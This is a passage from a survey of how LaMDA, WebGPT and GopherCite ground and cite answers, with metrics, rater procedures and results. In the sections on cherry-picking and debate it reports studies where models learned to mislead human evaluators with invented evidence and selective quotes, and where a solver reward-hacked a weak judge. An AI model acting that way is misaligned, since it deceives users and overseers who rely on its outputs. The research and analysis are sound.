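The training data came from a separate exercise in which crowdworkers held 4,000 conversations with the model and steered them towards requests for information. If three workers all knew a claim to be true, the researchers treated it as common knowledge and left it unchecked. For other claims, workers wrote the search queries they would use, edited the reply to fit what they found, and added URLs for material from the open web. The common knowledge rule saved a lot of work on obvious facts, but if three workers shared a misconception, the model would have learned from their error.

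### From draft to revised answer

LaMDA writes a reply in two stages. In the first, which the paper calls "Base", the model drafts an answer from the conversation alone. In the second, "Research", the same model reads the conversation and the draft, and generates either a query or a finished reply. The first word it generates determines which. A query goes to a calculator, a translator and a search system, and the search system returns snippets of text with their URLs. The model then reads the results and either replies to the user or issues another query, up to a fixed limit.

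Crowdworkers with the same tools looked up claims in LaMDA's drafts and rewrote the drafts to match what they found. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to imitate both the queries and the rewriting.

In the paper's main example, one of its authors asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft praised her later work and added that she was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. The dates make this plausible-sounding claim unlikely, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

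In the research stage, the model searched for "Miró and Gascoigne". The first snippet came from a gallery's collection website and described Gascoigne as an inspiration to people who find their calling late in life. The model repeated the query and got the next result, a passage about how she practiced avant-garde Japanese flower arrangement before she took up sculpture. In its final reply, the model called her life course inspiring, asked whether the user knew about the flower arrangement, and linked to the gallery's page.

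LaMDA replaced the claim that Gascoigne had influenced Miró with a different statement that had a source. It did not correct the claim, and neither snippet mentioned Miró, so the search had found no evidence for or against it. LaMDA could drop a true claim about a little-known artist in the same way. The user, who never saw the draft, was better off with the revised reply, but someone who already believed the original claim would have gone on believing it.

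In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) later measured how often this kind of replacement happens. They gave existing texts to LaMDA's research stage as if they were its own drafts, and annotators judged whether each revision completely preserved the original intent. For texts written by PaLM, another Google model, it did so in 26% of answers to factual questions and 40% of reasoning chains. For LaMDA's own conversational answers, the figure was 21%. One passage gave the year an Indian pay commission submitted its report as 2016 instead of 2015. The research stage replaced the passage with a remark about the minimum salary for new government employees.

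The average share of sentences that passed the AIS test, with the retrieved documents as the source, did rise by 11 or 12 percentage points on each of the three sets. For LaMDA's conversational answers, it rose from 16% to 27%. Even 27% is far below the groundedness measured in Google's own test, although the questions were different and the AIS scoring also penalized sentences such as "I agree". Gao and colleagues also caution that LaMDA was not designed to preserve a text. In a conversation, where many different replies are acceptable, a change of subject may do little harm.

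### Results

The full LaMDA model, from early 2022, reached 73.2% groundedness and 65% citation accuracy. These results are weak evidence about current chatbots, but they are still useful for showing how the metrics behave.

The first two columns of figures below come from Thoppilan and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from them using the definitions. Since informativeness equals groundedness multiplied by C/N, dividing informativeness by groundedness gives C/N, the share of all responses that made a claim. Subtracting informativeness from C/N gives the share of all responses that made a claim without full support.

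| Model | Groundedness (%) | Informativeness (%) | Made a claim (% of all) | Claim without support (% of all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 2 billion parameters | 45.0 | 29.2 | 65 | 36 |
| Pretrained, 8 billion | 47.1 | 29.5 | 63 | 33 |
| Pretrained, 137 billion | 57.9 | 41.3 | 71 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned for quality and safety only, 137 billion | 67.9 | 50.5 | 74 | 24 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 53.0 | 41.8 | 79 | 37 |
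| LaMDA, 8 billion | 64.6 | 50.2 | 78 | 28 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 73.2 | 62.3 | 85 | 23 |

Larger models scored higher on groundedness, perhaps because they can memorize more uncommon facts. But memorized facts can become outdated, such as the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal, which is one reason to give a model a search tool. With fine-tuning and search, the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA scored higher on both metrics than a pretrained model 17 times its size.

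At the largest model size, most of the improvement in groundedness came from fine-tuning for quality and safety, which raised it from 57.9% to 67.9%. Further training with search tools added 5.3 points. The quality and safety fine-tuning likely helped partly because raters were instructed to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, so a system that selects sensible replies will tend to select correct ones.

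The 5.3-point gain from search is also uncertain. If we treat the two models' replies as independent samples, its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about ten points. The rise in informativeness, from 50.5% to 62.3%, is well outside sampling error.

The last two columns help explain this pattern. After training with search tools, LaMDA made claims in 85% of its responses, up from 74%, while the share of responses with an unsupported claim hardly changed (24% to 23%). Search seems mainly to have led the model to make more supported claims. At the smallest size, groundedness rose by eight points between the pretrained model and LaMDA, yet users would have met unsupported claims about as often as before, which neither groundedness nor informativeness shows on its own.

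#### Comparison with people

Crowdworkers also wrote replies to samples from the test sets, with instructions to be safe, interesting, grounded and informative. When they could use search tools, they scored far higher than LaMDA on groundedness and informativeness. Without the tools, they scored lower than LaMDA on informativeness, but this comparison favours the model because it could still search. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may be a weak baseline, since they had little training and no incentive to write excellent replies.

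#### LaMDA as Mount Everest

In another test, the researchers had LaMDA play Mount Everest by starting each conversation with a greeting in which the mountain introduced itself. Crowdworkers talked to it, and a second group rated its replies. The raters marked 65% of LaMDA's replies as helpful, meaning both correct and useful, compared with 18% for the pretrained model in the same role. However, about 30% of LaMDA's replies contained facts that raters could not attribute to known sources.

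This 30% is a share of all responses, so the comparable figure from the main test is the 23% in the table's last column. The main test's 27% figure for ungrounded responses is a share only of the responses that made claims. LaMDA therefore seems to have done somewhat worse as the mountain, though the questions were different and covered a single subject.

### Groundedness and factuality

The LaMDA paper is inconsistent about how groundedness relates to truth. Its abstract says, "We quantify factuality using a groundedness metric", but its introduction acknowledges that grounding in known sources "does not guarantee factual accuracy". The paper argues that grounding still lets users, or other systems, judge a response by how reliable its source is and how faithfully the response reproduces it.

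This is a good argument for citing sources, but it does not justify groundedness as the metric. A user can judge a source only if the reply identifies one, and a reply can be grounded without doing so. At 65% citation accuracy, about a third of the responses that needed a URL had none. The argument depends on what share of responses were both grounded and cited, which the paper does not report. If the two metrics had the same denominator, that share could be anywhere between 38% and 65%.

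Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, point out that LaMDA leaves verification to the user, who is given a URL and has to find the relevant passage on the page. LaMDA's raters had checked claims against search results they chose themselves, and users would often have had to do the same. In Nakano and colleagues' WebGPT, people also consulted the sources when making the judgements used to train the model.

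The abstract's claim is easier to defend given what the raters did. They judged correctness, so their verdicts are some evidence of factuality, and probably better evidence than AIS verdicts, because AIS raters had to ignore whether the source was right. However, the LaMDA raters had to decide what search results agree on, and the score doesn't record which page they relied on. Checking a doubtful groundedness rating from 2022 would therefore require a new search of a web that has since changed, whereas anyone can check an AIS rating by rereading the same source.

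Later researchers have mostly used "groundedness" more narrowly. *Hallucination-Free?* notes that by 2024 computer scientists used it to mean adherence to the documents a system receives, even if those documents are irrelevant or wrong. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) follows this usage. Its judge models compare a long response with the user's request and the accompanying document, and the response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim.

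This stricter test favors short, safe responses even more, so the benchmark also disqualifies responses that do not properly address the request. In one example, a user asks for the main causes of the Great Depression according to a document, and the response does not address the request for main causes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which updates the benchmark, keeps the rule and counts such responses as inaccurate. The rule serves a similar purpose to informativeness, but it catches responses full of supported facts about the wrong thing, which are informative by LaMDA's definition.

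## WebGPT: answers judged on the passages they quote

OpenAI's WebGPT appeared in December 2021, a month before LaMDA. It is a version of GPT-3 that searches the web through a plain text browser, copies extracts from the pages it visits, and writes a paragraph-length answer from them. The people whose ratings trained WebGPT read those extracts next to the answer, whereas LaMDA gave its users a link and left them to find the relevant passage on the page.

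Jacob Hilton, who led WebGPT with Nakano and two others, gives some of the reasons for building it in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He wanted language models that rarely state negligent falsehoods, much as Evans and colleagues had proposed, and he credits retrieval with making it possible to judge accuracy better. Developers usually add retrieval to give a model more knowledge, but in WebGPT it also gave the judges passages to check the answers against.

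### Browsing and quoting

At each step the model receives a summary containing the question, the text of the current page and a record of its past actions. It replies with a single command, which can search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, or go back. The model retains nothing between steps except what the next summary contains.

The model collects evidence by issuing a "Quote" command with a stretch of text. If that text occurs on the current page, the browser stores it along with the page's title and domain name. The model can't invent a quotation this way, although it can still misuse a real one.

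Browsing ends when the model gives the command to answer, or when it reaches a limit on the number of actions (100 in the main tests) or on the total length of its extracts. The model can also stop without answering by marking a question as nonsense or controversial. Otherwise, if it has at least one extract, it receives the question and the numbered extracts and writes an answer that cites them by number.

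The model no longer sees the web pages when it writes, so a labeler who reads the extracts has the same source text as the model, though the model can also draw on what it learned in training. But both lack the text around the extracts. If a page sets out a myth in one paragraph and refutes it in the next, an extract of the first paragraph will seem to support the myth.

Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions, so Nakano and colleagues removed Reddit and Quora from the search results to stop the model from copying other people's answers. They also hid any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

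### One comparison, step by step

Contractors produced about 6,000 demonstrations, in which they used the browser themselves to research and answer a question, and about 21,500 comparisons, in which they judged two answers to the same question. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around ten. Most of the 56 contractors had a university degree, and the busiest five supplied about half of the data.

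Nakano and colleagues print two answers to the question of why we decided that certain words were bad, one by their largest model and one by a demonstrator. A labeler comparing them would first check that the question makes sense, then read the model's answer and the passages it quotes. According to that answer, every word has its own history, bad words tend to insult groups of people or concern things people avoid discussing in public, and people use them when they feel strong emotions.

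Next, she rates how trustworthy the answer's references are. The model collected extracts from three websites but cites only one, a Vermont Public Radio page that draws on a professor of cognitive science, so she needs to rate only that page. She then marks how well supported and how relevant each claim in the answer is. The claim about each word's history closely follows an extract. The opening remark, that everyone learns not to use certain words in public, has no citation but passes as common knowledge. The claim about strong emotions is supported but does little to explain why people consider the words bad.

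She repeats these steps for the demonstrator's answer, which is harder to judge. One of its sources says that courts presume harm from speech in cases of discrimination or sexual harassment, then discusses the original justification for obscenity laws. The answer conflates the two by referring to "these obscenity laws", so the claim deserves a lower mark for support. The answer also repeats Dictionary.com's claim that racist comparisons of Black people to apes "date back hundreds of centuries", which would be tens of thousands of years. The website presumably meant hundreds of years, but a labeler who trusts Dictionary.com would mark the claim as supported because the extract contains those words.

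Finally, she compares the two answers on how much unsupported and irrelevant information they contain, how useful the rest is, and how coherent they are. She then gives an overall preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The instructions encouraged labelers to use their own judgement, but to give the most weight to unsupported information, then to whether the answer deals with the core question, and less to additional helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material. The model's answer would probably win on those priorities because it stays close to its source, although the demonstrator's has more concrete detail.

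Labelers did not have to look anything up, because Nakano and colleagues considered independent research too difficult and subjective to require. They defined a "supported" claim as one that is backed by a reliable reference or is common knowledge. This is stricter than AIS, whose raters had to ignore whether a source was reliable, but looser in that a sentence with no source can pass. Such a sentence could be "Paris is in France" or a misconception that the labeler shares. When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it said that deciding which sources are reliable and which claims are too obvious to need support involves difficult judgement calls.

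### What the reward model learned from

Nakano and colleagues used only the overall preference in training. They merged "much better" with "better", so each ten-minute comparison yielded a win for A, a win for B or a tie. For most of the project, labelers could skip all the other ratings 90% of the time. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of those ratings, but this did not make it significantly more accurate.

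Support therefore influenced training only indirectly, by changing which answer a labeler preferred. An answer with one unsupported claim could still win if it was much more useful, and the training data did not record why it won. DeepMind's GopherCite, which followed a few months later, used a separate label for support.

The training had two main stages. In behavior cloning, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to issue the commands that the demonstrators had issued. They then used the comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer with its references and gives the answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts how often labelers will prefer one answer to the other:

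$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that labelers should prefer A about 88% of the time.

The best version of WebGPT used best-of-64 selection, which generates 64 answers in separate browsing sessions and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Labelers preferred the selected answers to those of the cloned model without selection 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to raise the score, was preferred to the same cloned model only 58% of the time and added little when combined with selection. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection may work better partly because 64 attempts can cover many more websites and the reward model can score the results after browsing is finished.

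The comparisons were noisy. Two labelers agreed 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time, with half credit when only one of the two called a tie. Labelers who picked a side at random would have agreed 50% of the time.

### Results

Labelers preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A perfect imitation of the demonstrators should score 50%, so the gain probably came from training on comparisons between answers. The test used the same procedure that had been used to collect those comparisons, and both answers included references, so it measures how well the model met the standard it was trained on.

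The second test set WebGPT against the highest-voted answers on Reddit, and WebGPT won 69% of the time. Reddit answers rarely have citations, so Nakano and colleagues removed the references from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. These contractors had to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. The 69% therefore doesn't measure attribution, and Nakano and colleagues trusted it less than the 56% because answers are hard to check without references and people on ELI5 want original explanations, which the test did not reward.

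Neither figure measures how often WebGPT's extracts supported what it wrote. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, using a sentence-by-sentence version of AIS. Three annotators read WebGPT's answers to 100 ELI5 questions together with its extracts and found full support for 95% of the sentences, partial support for 2% and none for 3%. The researchers also gave the same extracts to two models without WebGPT's training. The extracts fully supported 85% of the sentences written by GPT-3.5 and 61% of those written by Alpaca, a much smaller open model.

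WebGPT learned to stay close to its sources, even though no one trained it on a label for support. The comparisons may not be the cause, because the demonstrations had also taught it to write from extracts, and Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to that kind of fine-tuning in general. They also checked whether the extracts for 20 questions contained enough information for an answer. WebGPT's extracts did for 85% of the questions, compared with 50% for the human demonstrators' extracts and 45% for passages from a plain Bing search.

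#### The answer about wishes

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the best WebGPT model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. All three sizes of WebGPT did better than GPT-3, and the larger ones gave more answers that were both true and informative. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you.

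WebGPT did worse when asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. Its answer began by saying that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues chose this example to show that WebGPT sometimes quotes highly unreliable sources. GPT-3, which had no sources to quote, replied that it had no comment.

If the extract makes the same claim about wishes, the answer passes the AIS test, since a reader can affirm it "according to" the website. Under WebGPT's definition it should fail, because the reference is not reliable. The labelers' instructions therefore covered this case, but the model had not learned to follow them here. Nakano and colleagues blame the change of subject, since ordinary ELI5 questions rarely lead to websites about the power of thought and so gave the model little practice at rejecting them. They suggest training on questions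 chosen to cause such failures, with close attention to how labelers rate the trustworthiness of sources. Labelers had already been giving such ratings, but these were not given to the reward model.

### The case for references

Nakano and colleagues give three reasons for having people judge answers by their references. The first is that feedback becomes more accurate, because it is easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Their own work supports this, because labelers found it hard to spot subtle errors. For that reason, they did not directly test their belief that WebGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3 on ELI5 questions.

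They also expect less noise, because it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for checking support than for checking truth, and labelers who follow the same procedure should agree more often. This is plausible, but they give no agreement rate for answers without references to compare with the 73%. The labelers were also judging which answer was better overall, which leaves a lot of room for taste even if they agree on how well each claim is supported.

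The last reason is transparency. Developers can inspect every query and click that led to an answer, and users can follow up the sources. Neither is possible with GPT-3. But citations make an answer look more authoritative, a danger that researchers have since tested on readers.

The argument about accuracy is the strongest. A claim backed by a reliable source is probably true, provided that the labeler sees a fair sample of what reliable sources report, but in WebGPT the system under evaluation chooses that sample.

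### Cherry-picking

Nakano and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their procedure rewards a model for finding references that labelers will consider convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable and questions become harder or more subjective. OpenAI wrote that citing sources will "eventually" not be enough for evaluating factual accuracy.

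Best-of-64 selection shows how this could happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose that one browsing session in twenty comes back with a persuasive passage in favor of a false claim. The chance that at least one of 64 sessions does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%.$$

If the reward model scores that passage highest, the labeler sees it and never learns about the other 63 sessions, most of which may have found the opposite. The answer would still get a perfect attribution score, since a respectable source can fully support every claim in it. A wide search makes selection useful, but it also makes this failure more likely.

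Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT usually accepts the assumptions in a question. They ran a small experiment on ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, with a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the skeptical question was "Could the moon landing really be fake?", the neutral one asked when the landing happened, and the affirming one asked why the government faked it. Three sizes of WebGPT answered all 60 questions. The researchers checked the central and specific claims in each answer and marked the answer inaccurate if more than about a quarter of those claims could not be easily verified.

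At all three model sizes, questions that affirmed a false belief tended to get inaccurate answers more often. But the models refuted the beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the largest model did so most. There was no clear evidence that a question's stance changed how often a model endorsed the belief.

This is weak evidence. Each model answered only 20 questions of each kind, and if 10 of the 20 answers were inaccurate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 27% to 73%. The questions also differ in more than stance. Anyone can look up the date of the moon landing, but a question about why the government faked it has no straightforward answer, so a model may make more unverifiable claims even if it doesn't accept the premise. Most importantly for the objection, the experiment scored only the answers, not the choice of references, so it can't show whether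 the model passed over better evidence.

Another test used 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?", taken from the cloned model without selection. Twenty mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. A labeler could find good support for every sentence in an answer about American weddings and have no reason to mark it down.

#### Later evidence

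Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, ran a far larger test of how wording affects answers. They turned 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and robotics into 54,756 questions, some leaning towards the right answer and others towards a wrong one. Nine open models often scored well on average, but almost never answered every version of a question about the same case correctly. This is a strict standard, because a case with yes-or-no questions had about 63 of them on average. A model with an independent 98% chance of getting each one right would pass only 28% of these cases. The models had no search tool, so the results don't cover how wording affects the choice of sources. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the sentiment of a query carries over into the answers of AI search engines.

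*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) offers more direct evidence about training on human approval. Its models answered questions about a passage and argued for their answers. They made up evidence before and after this training, but human evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. The models also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support wrong answers, and these arguments were hard to judge even for evaluators who checked them against the text. WebGPT's quote command prevents invented quotations, but it doesn't stop a model from quoting misleading fragments.

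In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often commercial research tools give only one side of a debate. They counted an answer as one-sided if it had no statements supporting the view implied by the question or none opposing it. In their "deep research" modes, which search at length and write cited reports, GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the debate questions, YouChat to 63.1% and Microsoft's Copilot to 94.8%. Cherry-picking would produce this pattern, but the search results or the wording of the question could also produce it. The measure is also crude, since a single sentence for the other side makes an answer count as balanced.

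### Debate as a remedy

Nakano and colleagues suggest countering cherry-picking with debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know less than either decides which is right. For a system like WebGPT, this would mean training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, so the labeler would no longer depend on one model's choice of extracts. If one model quoted a website on the power of thought, its opponent could win by quoting a better source that contradicts it.

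Debate would make the labeler's job harder, however, bringing back some of the difficulty that references had removed. Labelers can check whether an extract supports a claim by reading carefully, but to decide between two sets of extracts they would have to weigh sources against each other.

#### Tests with cited sources

In the closest test, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. In the debate condition, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, citing web sources, and participants could question both. In the other condition, participants heard from a single adviser,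 which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, with gains of about seven points for both groups, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. The results for misleading advisers are the most relevant to cherry-picking. Participants ended up wrong in about half of the 140 sessions where they were right at first and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Every debate also included a model arguing for the wrong answer, but participants who were right at first changed their minds in only 12% to 20% of cases, depending on how confident they had been.

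The comparison probably makes debate look somewhat better than it is. The sessions with a single adviser came first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges in the debates were therefore more careful and practiced, although the two conditions started from similar accuracy.

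The set-up also differs from what Nakano and colleagues had in mind. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters a pool of sources for each claim, with both accurate material and misinformation, instead of having them search for evidence. The judges could not open the sources to check them. The researchers found accurate sources easily but often had to hunt for misinformation. So on the open web, the side arguing for the truth might have an advantage that this experiment removed, at least on subjects where good information is plentiful.

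In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also found that debate helps people. Their participants judged statements about little-known developments in science and technology. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above a coin toss. The debaters had no retrieved sources to cite. Advice from a single adviser did not improve accuracy. When other AI models judged the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall was not statistically significant. These mixed results matter because a developer who wanted to avoid paying people for every comparison would need a model to judge the debates.

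#### Debate in training

These experiments tested whether debate helps a judge, but Nakano and colleagues proposed it as a way to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution, a second copy of it wrote a criticism, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. Without the critic, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was about two points higher.

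Mathematics suited the experiment because the researchers could check every final answer. Kenton and colleagues name open-ended research, which has no answer key, among the tasks that most need such a method. Debate has helped people judge claims when the debaters cite sources, and it has improved training in mathematics, but none of these experiments trained a model to find and cite its own evidence while an opponent scrutinized its work.

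The mathematics experiment also points to a difficulty in doing so. In early runs, the critic learned to write very long critiques, which the judge favored, and it soon won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from making its case properly. The limit would be even more restrictive for a critic that has to quote its sources, since the longest extract behind WebGPT's answer about bad words is about 140 words.

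## GopherCite: verified quotes and the problem of false sources

In March 2022, three months after WebGPT, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind presented GopherCite, a system that gives a quotation with every answer. Software checks that the quotation occurs word for word in a retrieved document. The researchers asked raters whether each quotation supported its answer. They also had raters judge some of the same answers for truth, and far fewer of these were rated true than supported.

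### How software verifies a quote

GopherCite is a version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. It writes its answer and evidence as a single string of text containing a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from that document, with special markers around each part. In an example about the cartoon Scooby-Doo, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence about four teenagers and their talking Great Dane.

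The claim always comes before the quotation. If q is the question and c the documents, the probability of a response is

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c).$$

The model therefore writes its answer first and then picks a quotation to go with it. Menick and colleagues do not claim that the quotation explains why the model gave that answer.

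GopherCite uses constrained sampling to keep its quotations exact. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary of 32,000 words and pieces of words, then picks one. It can pick any token while writing the claim. When the model starts writing the title, the software blocks every token that doesn't continue the title of one of the documents. Inside the quotation, the model can only continue a passage from the documents, start another passage, or close the quotation. Without this constraint, the trained model's quotations were exact about 75% of the time.

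A quotation can join separate passages and leave out the text between them. One of the examples that Menick and colleagues wrote for Gopher uses an ellipsis to join "The balance sheet" to "best demonstrates the basic accounting equation". That quotation represents its source fairly, but the summary about deaths on Mount Everest showed how two genuine fragments can combine into a false statement.

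A quote counts as "verified" if it occurs in the document, whether that document is an encyclopedia, a novel, an advertisement or a hoax. Menick and colleagues gave the model whatever pages Google Search returned, without trying to exclude untrustworthy ones.

Some true claims also have no short quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting it would require checking every president's occupation.

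### Choosing an answer or declining

GopherCite sends the user's question to Google unchanged and takes up to ten results. It then writes a set of drafts, usually 16 or 64, cycling through the pages so that each draft uses a single page, and chooses among them by best-of-n selection.

The researchers trained the reward model on about 27,000 human comparisons and nearly 6,000 that they generated from a fact-checking dataset. They also trained it to predict whether raters would find an answer plausible and supported.

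The reward model takes the claim, the title and the quotation as input, but not the rest of the page. It also scores each draft separately, so a draft based on one page can score highest even if nine other pages contradict that page.

If even the best score falls below a threshold, the system can reply "I don't know". Raising the threshold makes it decline more questions.

### "Plausible" and "supported"

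Raters saw the claim in one box and the page title and quotation in another, but not the web address. They judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation", and whether it was supported, meaning the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true".

An answer can be plausible or supported without being both. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does. The quotation contained the same statement, so the answer was supported, but it explained nothing and raters marked it implausible. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a date in March 1977, which was plausible, but the lines it quoted contained no date.

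Under the instructions for "supported", raters also had to reject an answer "if you happen to know the answer is false". AIS has no such rule. In the example of the misprinted tourist brochure, under GopherCite's rule, a rater who knows when the bridge opened would reject the brochure's date, and a rater who doesn't know would accept it.

The label therefore mixes support with the rater's own knowledge. Let a be the share of claims that their sources support, p the share of those that are true, and k the share of supported but false claims that raters recognise as false. If raters otherwise judge correctly, the measured score is

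$$a\,[\,1 - k(1-p)\,].$$

System B in the invented example at the start made 100 claims, of which 60 were supported and true and 18 were supported but false. Raters who knew nothing about the subject would score it at 78%, while experts who spotted every error would score it at 60%. The rule brings the score closer to the truth when raters are knowledgeable, but it makes scores from different groups of raters hard to compare.

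Raters were not allowed to search for anything. The instructions also described every quotation as coming from Wikipedia and told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. This conflicts with the rule about known falsehoods if a rater spots an error in an article. The highest-scoring versions of GopherCite quoted from pages across the web, where the assumption is much less safe.

### Results

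The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The supervised model learned only from answers raters had approved, while the other version was trained further with reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gave its answers.

| | Natural Questions (%) | ELI5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first draft | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
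| Reinforcement learning, first draft | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8 (best of 64) | 66.9 (best of 16) |
| Dataset's own answer and evidence | 83.5 | – |

The best versions of GopherCite scored 80% on 115 short factual questions from Natural Questions and 67% on 121 requests for an explanation from ELI5, with margins of error of six to seven points. As in WebGPT, selecting from many drafts improved the scores considerably. The answers and passages that human annotators chose for Natural Questions scored only 83.5%, close to GopherCite's result. The ELI5 subset may have been easier than most ELI5 questions, because Menick and colleagues kept only those whose top answer on Reddit included a link, and such questions are more likely to have an answer that a source can support.

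When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, about 90% of its remaining answers on Natural Questions and about 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported. However, it also withheld good answers. Out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, the full system gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. When it declines 30 of them, it gives about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so it withholds 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The tradeoff is better on ELI5, where it withholds about 11 good answers per 100 questions to avoid 19 bad ones.

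The threshold can't detect a false source, because the reward model predicts only whether raters will accept the answer with that quotation. A clear sentence from an unreliable page may still score highly.

### TruthfulQA: supported answers that were false

To test truth separately, Menick and colleagues ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA and collected two sets of ratings for the same answers. For the first, raters saw each answer with its quotation and applied the usual labels. For the second, raters saw each answer without its quotation, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and whether it was informative.

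| | Plausible and supported (%) | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Truthful and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without quotes | – | 31.0 | 82.2 | 21.2 |
| GopherCite, supervised, best of 16 | 59.3 | 22.4 | 96.9 | 22.2 |

Of all answers, 59.3% were plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were truthful, so at least 36.9% were plausible and supported but untruthful. At most 38% of the plausible and supported answers were true. The questions invite popular errors, so this share would be higher for ordinary questions.

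Learning to quote did not make Gopher more truthful. GopherCite gave fewer evasive answers, which count as truthful on TruthfulQA, but hardly any more answers that were both truthful and informative. Its truthfulness score was low, whereas WebGPT's best model, which also cites the web, gave true answers 75% of the time on the same benchmark.

GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel "Fahrenheit 451". Raters marked both answers plausible and supported, though their comments suggest they knew the claims weren't literally true. But they rejected an answer, taken from a humorous article on palm reading, that the lines on a palm mean "you are a heartless pig".

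Menick and colleagues attribute these errors partly to rater training, which had not covered metaphor, satire or fiction, and partly to the format, which requires answers to include a quote. Few pages explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote something has little to quote for the true answer. On the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, GopherCite could quote an article debunking the claim, and it answered correctly. Menick and colleagues conclude that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

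That conclusion is right, but the slogan and the novel are weak examples of it because neither page contains an error. A page about Red Bull's slogan does not support the claim that the drink gives people wings, so the answer should have failed a strict test of support. The TruthfulQA gap includes both lenient judgements like these and answers that accurately repeat a false source, and the paper does not report how many there were of each. Stricter raters would correct the lenient judgements, but they would still pass an answer that accurately repeats a false page, as WebGPT's answer about the power of wishes probably did.

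### Propaganda with accurate citations

Search tools now quote and link to far more sources than GopherCite did, and some of those sources are propaganda. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) single out responses that are consistent with the evidence they cite but rely on unreliable or disinformation sources. Audits often use slightly different measures, such as how often a chatbot links to a bad source for any reason, including to debunk it.

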